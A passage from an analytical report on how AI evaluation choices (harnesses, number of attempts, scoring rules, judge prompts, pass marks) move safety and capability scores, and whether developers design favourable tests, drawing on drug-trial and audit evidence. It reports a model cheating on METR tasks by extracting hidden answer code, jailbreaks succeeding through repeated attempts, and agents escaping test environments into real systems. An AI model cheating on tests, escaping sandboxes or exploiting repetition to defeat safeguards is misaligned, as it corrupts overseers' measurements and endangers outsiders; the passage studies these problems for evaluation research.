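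Neither of Astra's scores is evidence of bad faith. ARC Prize published and labelled both, and plans to keep doing so, because they measure different things. It wants a like-for-like comparison between companies, and it believes that a future AI with general human-level ability should manage with the minimal interface. OpenAI wants tests to use the settings that its customers use. Confusion arose later, when news coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made this comparison itself. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement is still large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

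Safety scores also depend on the harness, though usually less. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers under a preregistered plan. Two of the harnesses changed average safety by less than two percentage points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. That harness splits each question into parts for several copies of the model, and the copies usually didn't see the multiple-choice options because the splitting had removed them.

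The averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On questions that tempt a model to flatter the user, the same harness lowered the safety score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. An evaluator therefore can't measure a harness's effect on one model and correct other models' scores by the same amount. Gringras discloses that Opus 4.6 built most of the test software, and reports that the 7.3-point finding holds when that model is excluded.

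### The number of attempts

An invented example shows how much depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a safeguard is meant to stop a model from helping with break-ins, and it fails on 0.5 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others. If $p$ is the failure rate and $n$ the number of attempts, the chance that a tester sees at least one failure is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

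If a model fails each attempt independently with probability $p = 0.005$, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 22 per cent in 50 attempts and over 99 per cent in 1,000. A protocol that allows 50 attempts and passes any model with no failures would pass this model about 78 per cent of the time. If three honest evaluators each run that protocol independently, all three will pass the model almost half the time.

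The tester who sees no failures in 50 attempts has still learned something, but less than the word "pass" suggests. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting $(1-p_U)^n = 0.05$ and solving for the bound gives

$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 attempts the bound is about 5.8 per cent, so the clean result is compatible with a safeguard more than ten times as leaky as the real one. The tester needs 598 clean attempts to bring the bound down to 0.5 per cent. (For the same reason, OpenAI's report that Astra went out of bounds in 0 per cent of cases means little without the number of cases.)

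Whether more attempts make a test stricter depends on the pass mark. In a test of 1,000 attempts, this safeguard would pass fewer than 1 in 100 tests if no failures were allowed, but about 97 in 100 if the failure rate only had to be below 1 per cent. An attacker who can try 1,000 times will almost certainly get through, whichever rule the test uses.

Published research on jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, has the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine an earlier paper's claim that one attack was better than another because it succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests, against 31 per cent for the other. The first attack had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the second had only one try. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success on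 each try has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

The team then tried asking the same question repeatedly. Another group had reported that plain harmful requests succeeded 31 per cent of the time against Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, when each got one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave each request 50 tries, with the model set to vary its answers widely, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded. The best specialised jailbreak in the other group's study scored 88 per cent. The two teams used different automatic judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of jailbreaks may come from repetition.

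The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts seldom are. Suppose the average failure rate is 0.5 per cent. If one request in 200 always gets through and the rest never do, repeating each request 50 times finds nothing new. If every request has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through on each attempt, about 22 per cent of them will get through at least once in 50 attempts. A skilled attacker also learns from each failed attempt, which a fixed list of prompts cannot reproduce. Evaluators have to know how failures are spread across requests before they can judge how much a given number of attempts reveals.

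### Scoring, and GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its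 tasks reliable.

Here the estimates from one evaluator's single set of runs differ more than twentyfold depending on one scoring rule. This isn't a sign of bad faith either, because METR followed its usual rule, published all three numbers and said that none was a robust measurement. There are reasonable arguments for different rules. A model that reads the answer from a hidden file has not shown that it can do a day's programming, so counting the run as a success overstates its programming skill. But finding and opening the hidden file is a useful skill for a hacker, so an evaluator worried about break-ins might not want to record it as a failure.

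METR could not determine from the test how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged from this evidence that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models. In this case, uncertainty about scoring made an outside evaluator more dependent on the developer's own figures.

This effect is unusually large, but the problem isn't new. METR's first figure for the earlier GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and OpenAI reports that it fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed successes that came from cheating.

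In many safety tests, another language model judges whether an answer is harmful, and its instructions are part of the protocol. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one judge model score them under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Small changes in wording, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", seem to have made it stricter.

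The range was much smaller than the headline 24.2 points for the dangers that concern most safety evaluators. It was 3.5 points for cybercrime and 4.3 for chemical and biological dangers. Judgements about copyright, the subject of a quarter of the requests, moved by up to 39.6 points. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the experiment can't show which instructions were right.

The form of the question can also affect scores. When Gringras gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, scores on most benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 points. The two forms needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole procedure rather than any change in the model. In the same study, a simple program that identified refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

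A judge's mistakes can swamp a rare danger. If $\alpha$ is the true share of harmful answers, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported share is

$$\text{reported share} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The judging system in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4 per cent of harmful answers and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. If it had the same error rates on the invented safeguard, a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent would appear as 38 per cent. The benchmark's designers chose this balance because they considered a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They warn readers not to take its absolute rates as precise, and they grade systems by comparison with a fixed reference.

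Some tests are less sensitive to the choice of judge. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on physical risks, rescored five models with two other judges, and no score moved by more than 1.5 points. In *VEILED-SH* (2026), a benchmark on veiled references to self-harm, removing one of three judges changed the results by at most 2.13 points. Both benchmarks gave their judges reference material for each case, whereas Zhang's judges had to apply a general definition of harm on their own. That probably explains much of the difference. However, agreement among judges does not guarantee that their scores are correct.

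Who made the judge may matter too. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a model's share of appropriate responses varied by up to about 20 percentage points depending on the judge, and the models' ranking changed when the researchers excluded judges made by each model's own company. The comparison used only 50 open-ended cases per model, but such an effect would matter because a developer that writes its own protocol is quite likely to use its own model as the judge.

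### Comparison group, pass mark and time

An uplift study can report a large or small danger from the same performance, depending on what the comparison group has. In another invented example, 10 per cent of untrained people complete a break-in with internet search, 15 per cent with last year's model and 20 per cent with the new one. The new model adds ten percentage points over search but five over last year's model. Comparing it with last year's model is a sensible way to decide whether this release increases the danger. But if every developer uses that comparison for every release, each increase can look small while the total danger keeps growing.

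The choice of human baseline also affects how good a model's score looks. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, because the scoring also rewards solving them in few moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3 per cent looks poor if the human baseline is taken to be 100 per cent, but respectable against OpenAI's estimate.

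Moving the pass mark can change whether a model passes an evaluation, even if its score stays the same. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a model passes by scoring below the mark. One reason to set that mark low is that someone may get more out of the model later. METR (2024) suggested a safety margin to cover improvements by the developer before its next evaluation, or by outsiders who steal the model. More models will pass under a protocol without this margin. METR ran early experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how large the margin should be.

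Gringras gives a reason to distrust another option open to developers, setting a pass mark on an average of several safety tests. The combined score from four benchmarks had a reliability of 0.251 on a scale from zero to one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. The score might be nearly useless or quite good, so a release decision should not depend on it.

Both models and evaluators work under time limits. A model that runs out of time fails tasks it might have finished, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that a timeout can make performance seem to have levelled off when it has not. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends measuring such effects by taking a completed run and calculating what it would have scored under a lower limit. Because the model and the run are the same, only the limit can explain the difference. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, success rose unevenly with spending.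 On a test of defensive security work, the runs that cost most were not necessarily the best.

These studies limit the model's resources rather than the evaluator's time, but a shortage of time probably affects results through the same choices. Evaluators in a hurry run fewer attempts with smaller budgets, which lowers the reported danger. They may also have no time to read the transcripts, which can raise the reported danger, as the first count for GPT-5.4 shows.

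### When a high score is the good result

Developers usually want low scores on tests of danger and high scores on tests of ability. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertises 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, along with the 0 per cent for going beyond the authorised target. Most of the choices described above can therefore help or hurt a developer, depending on what it wants to show. A large token budget, many attempts and a well-fitted harness help a company sell a capable model, but make it harder to show that the model can't do much harm.

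A company could exploit the harness's effect on scores without making a false statement, by using an elaborate harness for the scores it advertises and a basic one for its danger tests. OpenAI, however, publishes guidance for evaluators on getting the most out of its models, and asks them to run capability tests at least once in Codex, the harness its coding customers use. Getting more out of a model tends to raise its danger scores, so this guidance counts against the simple suspicion that developers want weak tests that make their models look safe.

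It is harder to tell which result a developer would prefer on a hacking evaluation, because a high score can both attract customers and oblige the company to restrict the model. The preference depends on the consequences of the result, which may change between releases. Outsiders can at least check whether the company used the same budget, harness and number of attempts to measure the danger as it did to advertise the ability. The sensitivity of results to method doesn't show whether companies and other interested parties actually choose methods that favour them.

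### If every test needs choices

Whoever runs a test has to choose a budget, a harness and a pass mark. A critic of the argument so far could say that an independent evaluator's score depends on its protocol as much as a developer's does, and that studies of how protocols affect scores therefore discredit both equally or neither.

The objection is right that no neutral protocol would reveal a model's true score, and independent evaluators don't have one either. But although testers have to choose a protocol, some choices are better than others. A tester can justify the choice by the question the evaluation is meant to answer, vary the protocol to see how much the result changes, and report what happened.

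Some protocol choices can be ruled out before any testing because they don't suit the claim being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score all models by the same criteria, but to let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. OpenAI similarly says that claims about what a model can do at its best need the strongest realistic setup, while claims that one model beats another need a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. Under either approach, a plain harness with a small budget is a poor basis for saying that a model cannot hack.

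Varying the remaining choices shows how much a conclusion depends on them. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a curve of performance against computing power instead of one score. Zhang suggests reporting the range of results across several wordings of the judge's instructions. Gringras uses a specification curve, which recalculates a result under many combinations of reasonable choices, 18 in the main version and 384 in a broader one. If a finding appears in nearly all of them, it matters less who chose the combination used for the headline result.

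The same flexibility makes selective reporting easier. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes AI systems that analysed a single dataset in many defensible ways and reached different conclusions. Those conclusions shifted with the instructions. Someone who wanted a particular answer could run hundreds of analyses and publish one. Tests of AI models can be abused in the same way, so a report has to include the variants its writer did not prefer. The Network asks evaluators who adjust a protocol during testing to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the result. A plan recorded in advance makes omissions easier to spot.

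These practices have limits. Whoever writes the protocol also chooses which variants to run, and a curve that stops at 10 million tokens doesn't show how the model would perform at 100 million. Running variants can't settle a disagreement about purpose, such as the one between ARC Prize and OpenAI over harnesses. It also takes money and time that outside evaluators often lack, so they have to vary the choices that are likely to matter most. For the hacking test, those are the token budget, the harness and the number of attempts. The wording of a judge's instructions matters much less, because a program can check whether the model found the flag.

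## Whether interested parties write favourable tests

A developer that could move a score by changing the harness may still choose the harness honestly. Researchers can learn how people with a stake in a result usually behave only by comparing many studies of similar questions, some by interested parties and some by others, and AI safety testing is too young to have enough of them. Medicine has a much longer record, because companies pay for many trials of their own products and most trial reports name the funder. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence on medical findings since the mid-1990s.

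### Company-funded trials in medicine

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, is a review published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combines 75 papers, each of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. *Epistemic Corruption* counts more than 8,000 trials across these papers. The review reports its findings as risk ratios, which divide the proportion of sponsored studies with a given result by the proportion of other studies with that result.

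| Compared with other studies, company-sponsored studies had | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers | Cochrane's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 | Not given |
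| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not given |

If 60 of every 100 independently funded trials favoured the drug (an invented figure), a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials did. That is a moderate difference, and most of the 76 would have been favourable even without sponsorship. The four papers on harms are too few to support a conclusion.

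Careless or dishonest conduct of the trials does not seem to explain the difference. Medical reviewers have standard checks for this, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, hid the next assignment from the staff who enrolled patients, kept track of everyone and reported all the outcomes. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these points. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks cannot explain the industry bias they found.

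This pattern would make sense if sponsors gained their advantage when the trials were designed. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the reviewers had several routes in mind, including the framing of the question, the study's design and analysis, and "spin" in the conclusions. But the review does not measure how much each route contributes. The last row of the table concerns how the trials were reported, which is unrelated to who chose the method.

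A company pays for a large trial when earlier evidence makes success likely, whereas a public funder may pay for one because doctors disagree. Company trials would then succeed more often even if every protocol were fair, and comparing trials by funding source can't separate this effect from bias.

More recent data have the same weakness. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares trials funded only by industry with trials that combined industry money with other sources. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials in the first group (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 in the second (80 per cent). Doctors probably cite successful trials more than failures, so both figures are likely to be higher than for trials in general. The study gives no sign that sponsors who make their full protocols available report fewer favourable results. Results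 favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of trials with a full protocol available and 84 per cent of those without, though only 50 trials lacked one and the difference could easily be chance.

### When rival companies test the same two drugs

Head-to-head trials, in which patients receive one of two competing drugs, can test the innocent explanation that companies only fund trials their drugs are likely to win. Sometimes both manufacturers have paid for trials of the same two drugs. If the explanation is right, the same drug should win in both companies' trials.

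Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, found 42 reports of trials of the newer schizophrenia drugs, 33 of them funded by drug companies. They replaced the drug names in the abstracts with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and hid the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors judged which drug each abstract favoured. Of the 30 abstracts they rated, 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. The proportion was similar among peer-reviewed papers, at 19 of 21. Trials of the same two drugs reached contradictory conclusions when different companies paid for them.

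Two team members also read the full reports to find choices that might have helped the sponsor. They knew who the sponsors were, which is a weakness.

The dose is their clearest example. Evidence from the mid-1990s put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. The manufacturer's own trials used 2 to 6 milligrams. Competitors consistently used higher doses, and several of their trials allowed up to 12. Olanzapine, by contrast, was often capped at 15 milligrams, which was too low to include its most effective dose, 20. In both cases, staff could follow the protocol perfectly and still give the rival's drug a poor chance.

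The choice of patients could matter as much. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of its competitors arrived, so some patients had already tried it without success. Few reports recorded whether the trial excluded these patients. A trial that included them tested risperidone partly on people it had already failed to help.

The statistical threshold was sometimes generous too. Some trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, and their designers must say in advance how much worse is acceptable. In two trials, a drug could pass with just over 60 per cent of its competitor's effect. Heres and colleagues also question choosing an outcome because the answer is already known. For example, a sponsor whose drug causes little weight gain might run a trial comparing its effect on weight with that of a drug known to cause a lot. The finding would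 be true, but doctors would learn little from it.

These explanations are plausible, but Heres and colleagues call them speculative. Showing that a suspect choice changed a result would require repeating the trial without it, and nobody did that. Heres and colleagues considered most of the problems subtle and did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead. Some of the choices had ordinary reasons, such as following the dose range in a manufacturer's package insert. The industry trials were also often better run than the nine without company funding, which had nine to 113 patients per group.

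Some of the 27 wins were probably deserved as well. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found real differences between the drugs: olanzapine, for instance, did better than quetiapine and risperidone, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. A trial by olanzapine's manufacturer that favoured olanzapine over quetiapine may therefore have been right, though the opposite result from quetiapine's manufacturer is harder to defend.

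The antipsychotic trials are the best support in medicine for the claim about self-interest, because their contradictory results rule out the possibility that every sponsor had picked the better drug. They are also the closest parallel to AI testing. Elicitation affects a model's results roughly as dose affects a drug's, and a tester can under-elicit a model by giving it a small token budget or a poorly suited harness, as Anthropic unintentionally did to OpenAI's models in 2025.

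Lisa Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, and colleagues evaluated 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. The Pink Sheet's *Antipsychotic Trials Biased Towards Sponsor’s Drug, Study Suggests* links to a report on their evaluation, according to which industry-sponsored head-to-head trials were "20 times more likely" to favour the sponsor's drug than a comparator. That figure is probably an odds ratio, which can be much larger than a ratio of percentages when most trials have the same result.

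However, animal studies of the same drugs suggest the opposite. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 studies of whether statins protect animals against atherosclerosis, the build-up of fat in the arteries, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry sponsorship. The written conclusions still favoured the statin more often in studies with industry money (18 of 19) than in those without (21 of 28), although a difference of that size could be chance.

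A likely reason is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to run an expensive human trial, so an overly favourable result costs them money later. AI developers may have a similar reason to want accurate results from their private tests, since they need to know whether a model can break into networks, whatever they would like to tell the public. If so, favourable design is more likely in the tests that a company publishes or uses to justify a release than in those it runs for its own information.

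### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The medical evidence compares studies that differ in many ways besides their funding. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report one on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential for pollution had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The experiment tested what happened when plants no longer hired and paid their own auditors.

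The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so that a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements. Plants under the usual system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
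- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The report calls these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the backchecks.

The team also sent the same engineers to a sample of those plants to measure honesty under the usual system. They found that 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very clean result. The reforms made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good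 ones. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

This is strong evidence that dependence on a client can corrupt an evaluator's work and that changing the incentives can undo much of the damage. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and backchecks. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped.

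But the experiment changed how auditors carried out and reported a method that neither they nor the plants had written. The regulations fixed the form of the report and the pollutants to measure, and auditors in both groups used the same standard procedures. The backchecks were unannounced, but auditors arranged their own visits in advance throughout the experiment. This advance notice might have favoured the plants, because a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day of the audit.

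The experiment therefore supports the claim about self-interest only indirectly. If a client's wishes can lead auditors to invent readings when the method is fixed, they would presumably also influence auditors who choose the method, since those auditors can help the client without lying. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI evaluators who depend on developers for income, and proposes paying them from a pooled fund.

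### FrontierMath

The best-documented AI case concerns mathematics rather than safety. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to create. Earlier models could solve no more than about 2 per cent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported a score of 25.2 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned of OpenAI's support for the benchmark that same day, from a footnote in a revised version of Epoch's paper.

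The footnote left out the terms of the arrangement. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained in an online post that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch was going to hold back. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

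Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. In the weeks between, readers took FrontierMath to be independent of the companies whose models it would rank.

The contract does not fully excuse Epoch AI for not being more open with the mathematicians. Epoch concedes that the contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that many of them did not know. The confidentiality agreements they had signed were meant to protect the problems. According to The Decoder, most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness, especially towards the mathematicians.

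OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. The held-back set was meant to let Epoch check without relying on that promise, but Epoch's descriptions of the set conflicted. Besiroglu described it as a set that OpenAI had not seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it and could not vouch for o3's score until it had run its own test. Epoch's later statement described 50 problems whose text OpenAI would receive without the solutions. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging muddled and argued for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Even without the solutions, a company with the text of a problem could have its own mathematicians solve it, or train a model on similar ones.

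Epoch's own test of o3, after its public release, gave a score of about 10 per cent, compared with the 25.2 per cent OpenAI had headlined. There are ordinary explanations for the gap. Dataconomy (2025) notes that OpenAI had described the higher score in December as the product of "aggressive" computing settings, and that its published results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The public version of o3 was tuned for use in products. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, and that it ran an earlier set of 180 problems while Epoch ran 290. OpenAI made a favourable choice in headlining the result of its most generous protocol, though it had partly disclosed this.

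Epoch has since compared how later OpenAI models perform on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. FrontierMath now has a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a harder one, Tier 4. OpenAI has all of the problems in Tiers 1–3 but not all of the solutions. For part of Tier 4, it has neither the problems nor the solutions.

| Model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
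|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

A model that had trained on the solutions should do better in the first column. On Tier 4 both models did much worse there, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is no evidence of over-fitting. On Tiers 1–3 GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher in the first column, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither of that model's differences between the columns was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 per cent interval of about −5 to 25 points for the ten-point difference, so the data are consistent with no benefit from access and with a large one. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard, which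 the Tier 4 results make doubtful. If the held-back problems are easier, the comparison could miss a benefit.

FrontierMath shows that a developer can own a supposedly independent test and keep its role secret through a contract. It is weaker evidence that developers write favourable tests. Epoch and the mathematicians wrote the problems. Epoch says that OpenAI supplied technical expertise as well as money, but nothing suggests that OpenAI steered the problems towards its models' strengths. OpenAI did have privileged access to the test and authority over its infrastructure, and readers who didn't know this could not take it into account.

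### Llama 4 on LM Arena

Meta made a more plainly favourable choice with Llama 4. LM Arena is a public leaderboard where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that one of the models, Maverick, ranked near the top. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but not prominently. LM Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer, and they tightened their rules. The released version later ranked far lower.

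Meta controlled only which version of its model was used in this test. Others wrote the test, collected the votes and calculated the ranking, but the choice of version was enough to make an honestly run test misleading about the product. A developer could do the same in a safety test by submitting a snapshot that refuses more requests than the one its customers will get. Outside safety testers might not notice, because they often work on early snapshots. No evidence has emerged that any developer has done this on purpose.

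### Faulty tests and favourable tests

In some of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of a test and into real systems, the test environments came from Irregular, a security company that builds hacking evaluations. Several developers had relied on it. When developers share a supplier, one design mistake by that supplier can affect several companies' evaluations at once, so agreement among the companies is weak evidence that the tests are sound.

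These incidents are poor evidence of self-interest, though. A test environment that lets an agent reach real systems is faulty, but the fault harms outsiders and embarrasses both the developer and the supplier. A favourable design is one whose errors tend to help whoever chose or paid for it. Identifying one requires checking whom an error helped and whether other errors helped the same party.

FrontierMath had faults of this kind as well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. These errors do not suggest that anyone rigged the benchmark for its sponsor. In one check of Tier 4, Epoch found that GPT-5.2 Pro had lost credit it should have received because of faults in two problems.

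A test can become biased in a developer's favour without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer's hacking test contains ten mistakes, five that raise the model's score and five that lower it. If the score is alarmingly high, staff read the transcripts, find the five mistakes that raised it and correct them. If the score is low, staff are relieved and don't look for mistakes. Over many releases, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that lower the score, even though every correction was right. This could happen at a developer with honest staff and a strong interest in good news, and it would be hard to see from outside because the company would have a good reason for each change.

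### Bad news from partners

Outside evaluators do publish results that hurt the companies they depend on, which suggests that developers' influence over their partners is not strong. Epoch had received money from OpenAI when it reported that o3 scored about 10 per cent on a benchmark where OpenAI had advertised 25 per cent. METR relies on the companies for access, but it has published critical reviews of both OpenAI and Anthropic and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic used its own tests and judged two of OpenAI's models favourably.

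These cases are good evidence against the crude view that a developer can secure a clean result by giving an evaluator money or access. They are weaker evidence about tests that developers write. METR and Epoch chose their own methods, so their reports show what happens when an outsider controls the method and is allowed to publish. Only in the Anthropic case did an interested party design the test, and Anthropic knew that OpenAI was preparing a report on Claude. The published cases are also a selected sample, because an evaluator who chose a gentler method to keep a client, or whose contract forbade publication, would not have published an embarrassing report.

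### How far the evidence carries over to AI

In some ways AI testing leaves more room for favourable design than drug testing does. Drug trials have long-established rules on randomisation and reporting, and the sponsored trials in the Cochrane review met the standard checks as well as the others did. AI evaluation has fewer settled rules, and its tests are cheaper and faster to repeat. An AI developer can try ten harnesses in a few days and publish the best result, whereas running a large drug trial ten times would be very expensive.

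Reporting only the most favourable of several results makes a model look better than it does on average, even without any bad intention. Suppose that ten equally reasonable protocols give independent scores, normally distributed around the same average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The most favourable of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.6 points, better for the developer than that average. Readers who see only that score cannot correct for the selection because they do not have the other nine.

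AI tests are easy to repeat, which also helps outsiders catch favourable choices. Epoch could test o3 soon after its release, and LM Arena could rank the public version of Llama 4, while a doubtful drug trial might take years to repeat. But outsiders can repeat tests this way only once a model is public. The tests that inform the decision to release it happen earlier, when the developer controls all access.

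Interests are also less clear in AI than in medicine. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective and safe, whereas an AI developer may have reasons to want a model's score on a hacking test to be either high or low. The developer may also suffer badly if it releases a model whose dangers it missed. The medical estimates therefore can't simply be applied to AI, and there is no reason to expect developer-written safety tests to come out favourable 1.27 times as often as independent ones.

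The Gujarat experiment applies best to evaluators who carry out a set protocol for a developer that hires and pays them. Even there, backchecks of AI evaluations would miss a favourable choice of tasks unless the checkers used their own tasks. An engineer who measures the same chimney a week later gets close to the true level of pollution, but someone who repeats a developer's hacking test also repeats any bias in its tasks.

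No one appears to have measured sponsor bias in AI safety tests by comparing many developer-written tests with independent ones on the same risks. Epoch's comparison of seen and held-back problems comes closest, but it covers mathematics and measures only whether access to the answers helped. The medical benchmark in which models' rankings changed when the judges came from their own companies is also relevant, but it tested one design choice in a small sample.

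A study on the Cochrane model would need far more evaluations than one research group could easily assemble. If 60 per cent of independent tests and 76 per cent of developers' tests came out favourable, researchers would need about 130 of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also have to agree on what counts as "favourable" across tests that differ in risk, model and pass mark. This is easier in drug trials, where a drug either beats a comparator or does not.

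For now, it is reasonable to expect some favourable design where a developer writes the test, gains from the result and can keep the alternatives private, because interested parties in other fields have designed trials in their own favour even when they ran them well. How much this distorts AI safety results is unknown. A paired experiment could measure the effect. The developer and an outside team would each write a full protocol for the same question before seeing any scores, and a third group would run both on the same model. This would take fewer evaluations than a Cochrane-style study because comparing the two results within each model removes the differences between models. To include unreleased models, the experiment would need the consent of the developers whose choices it was testing.

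## What developers' agreements with evaluators allow

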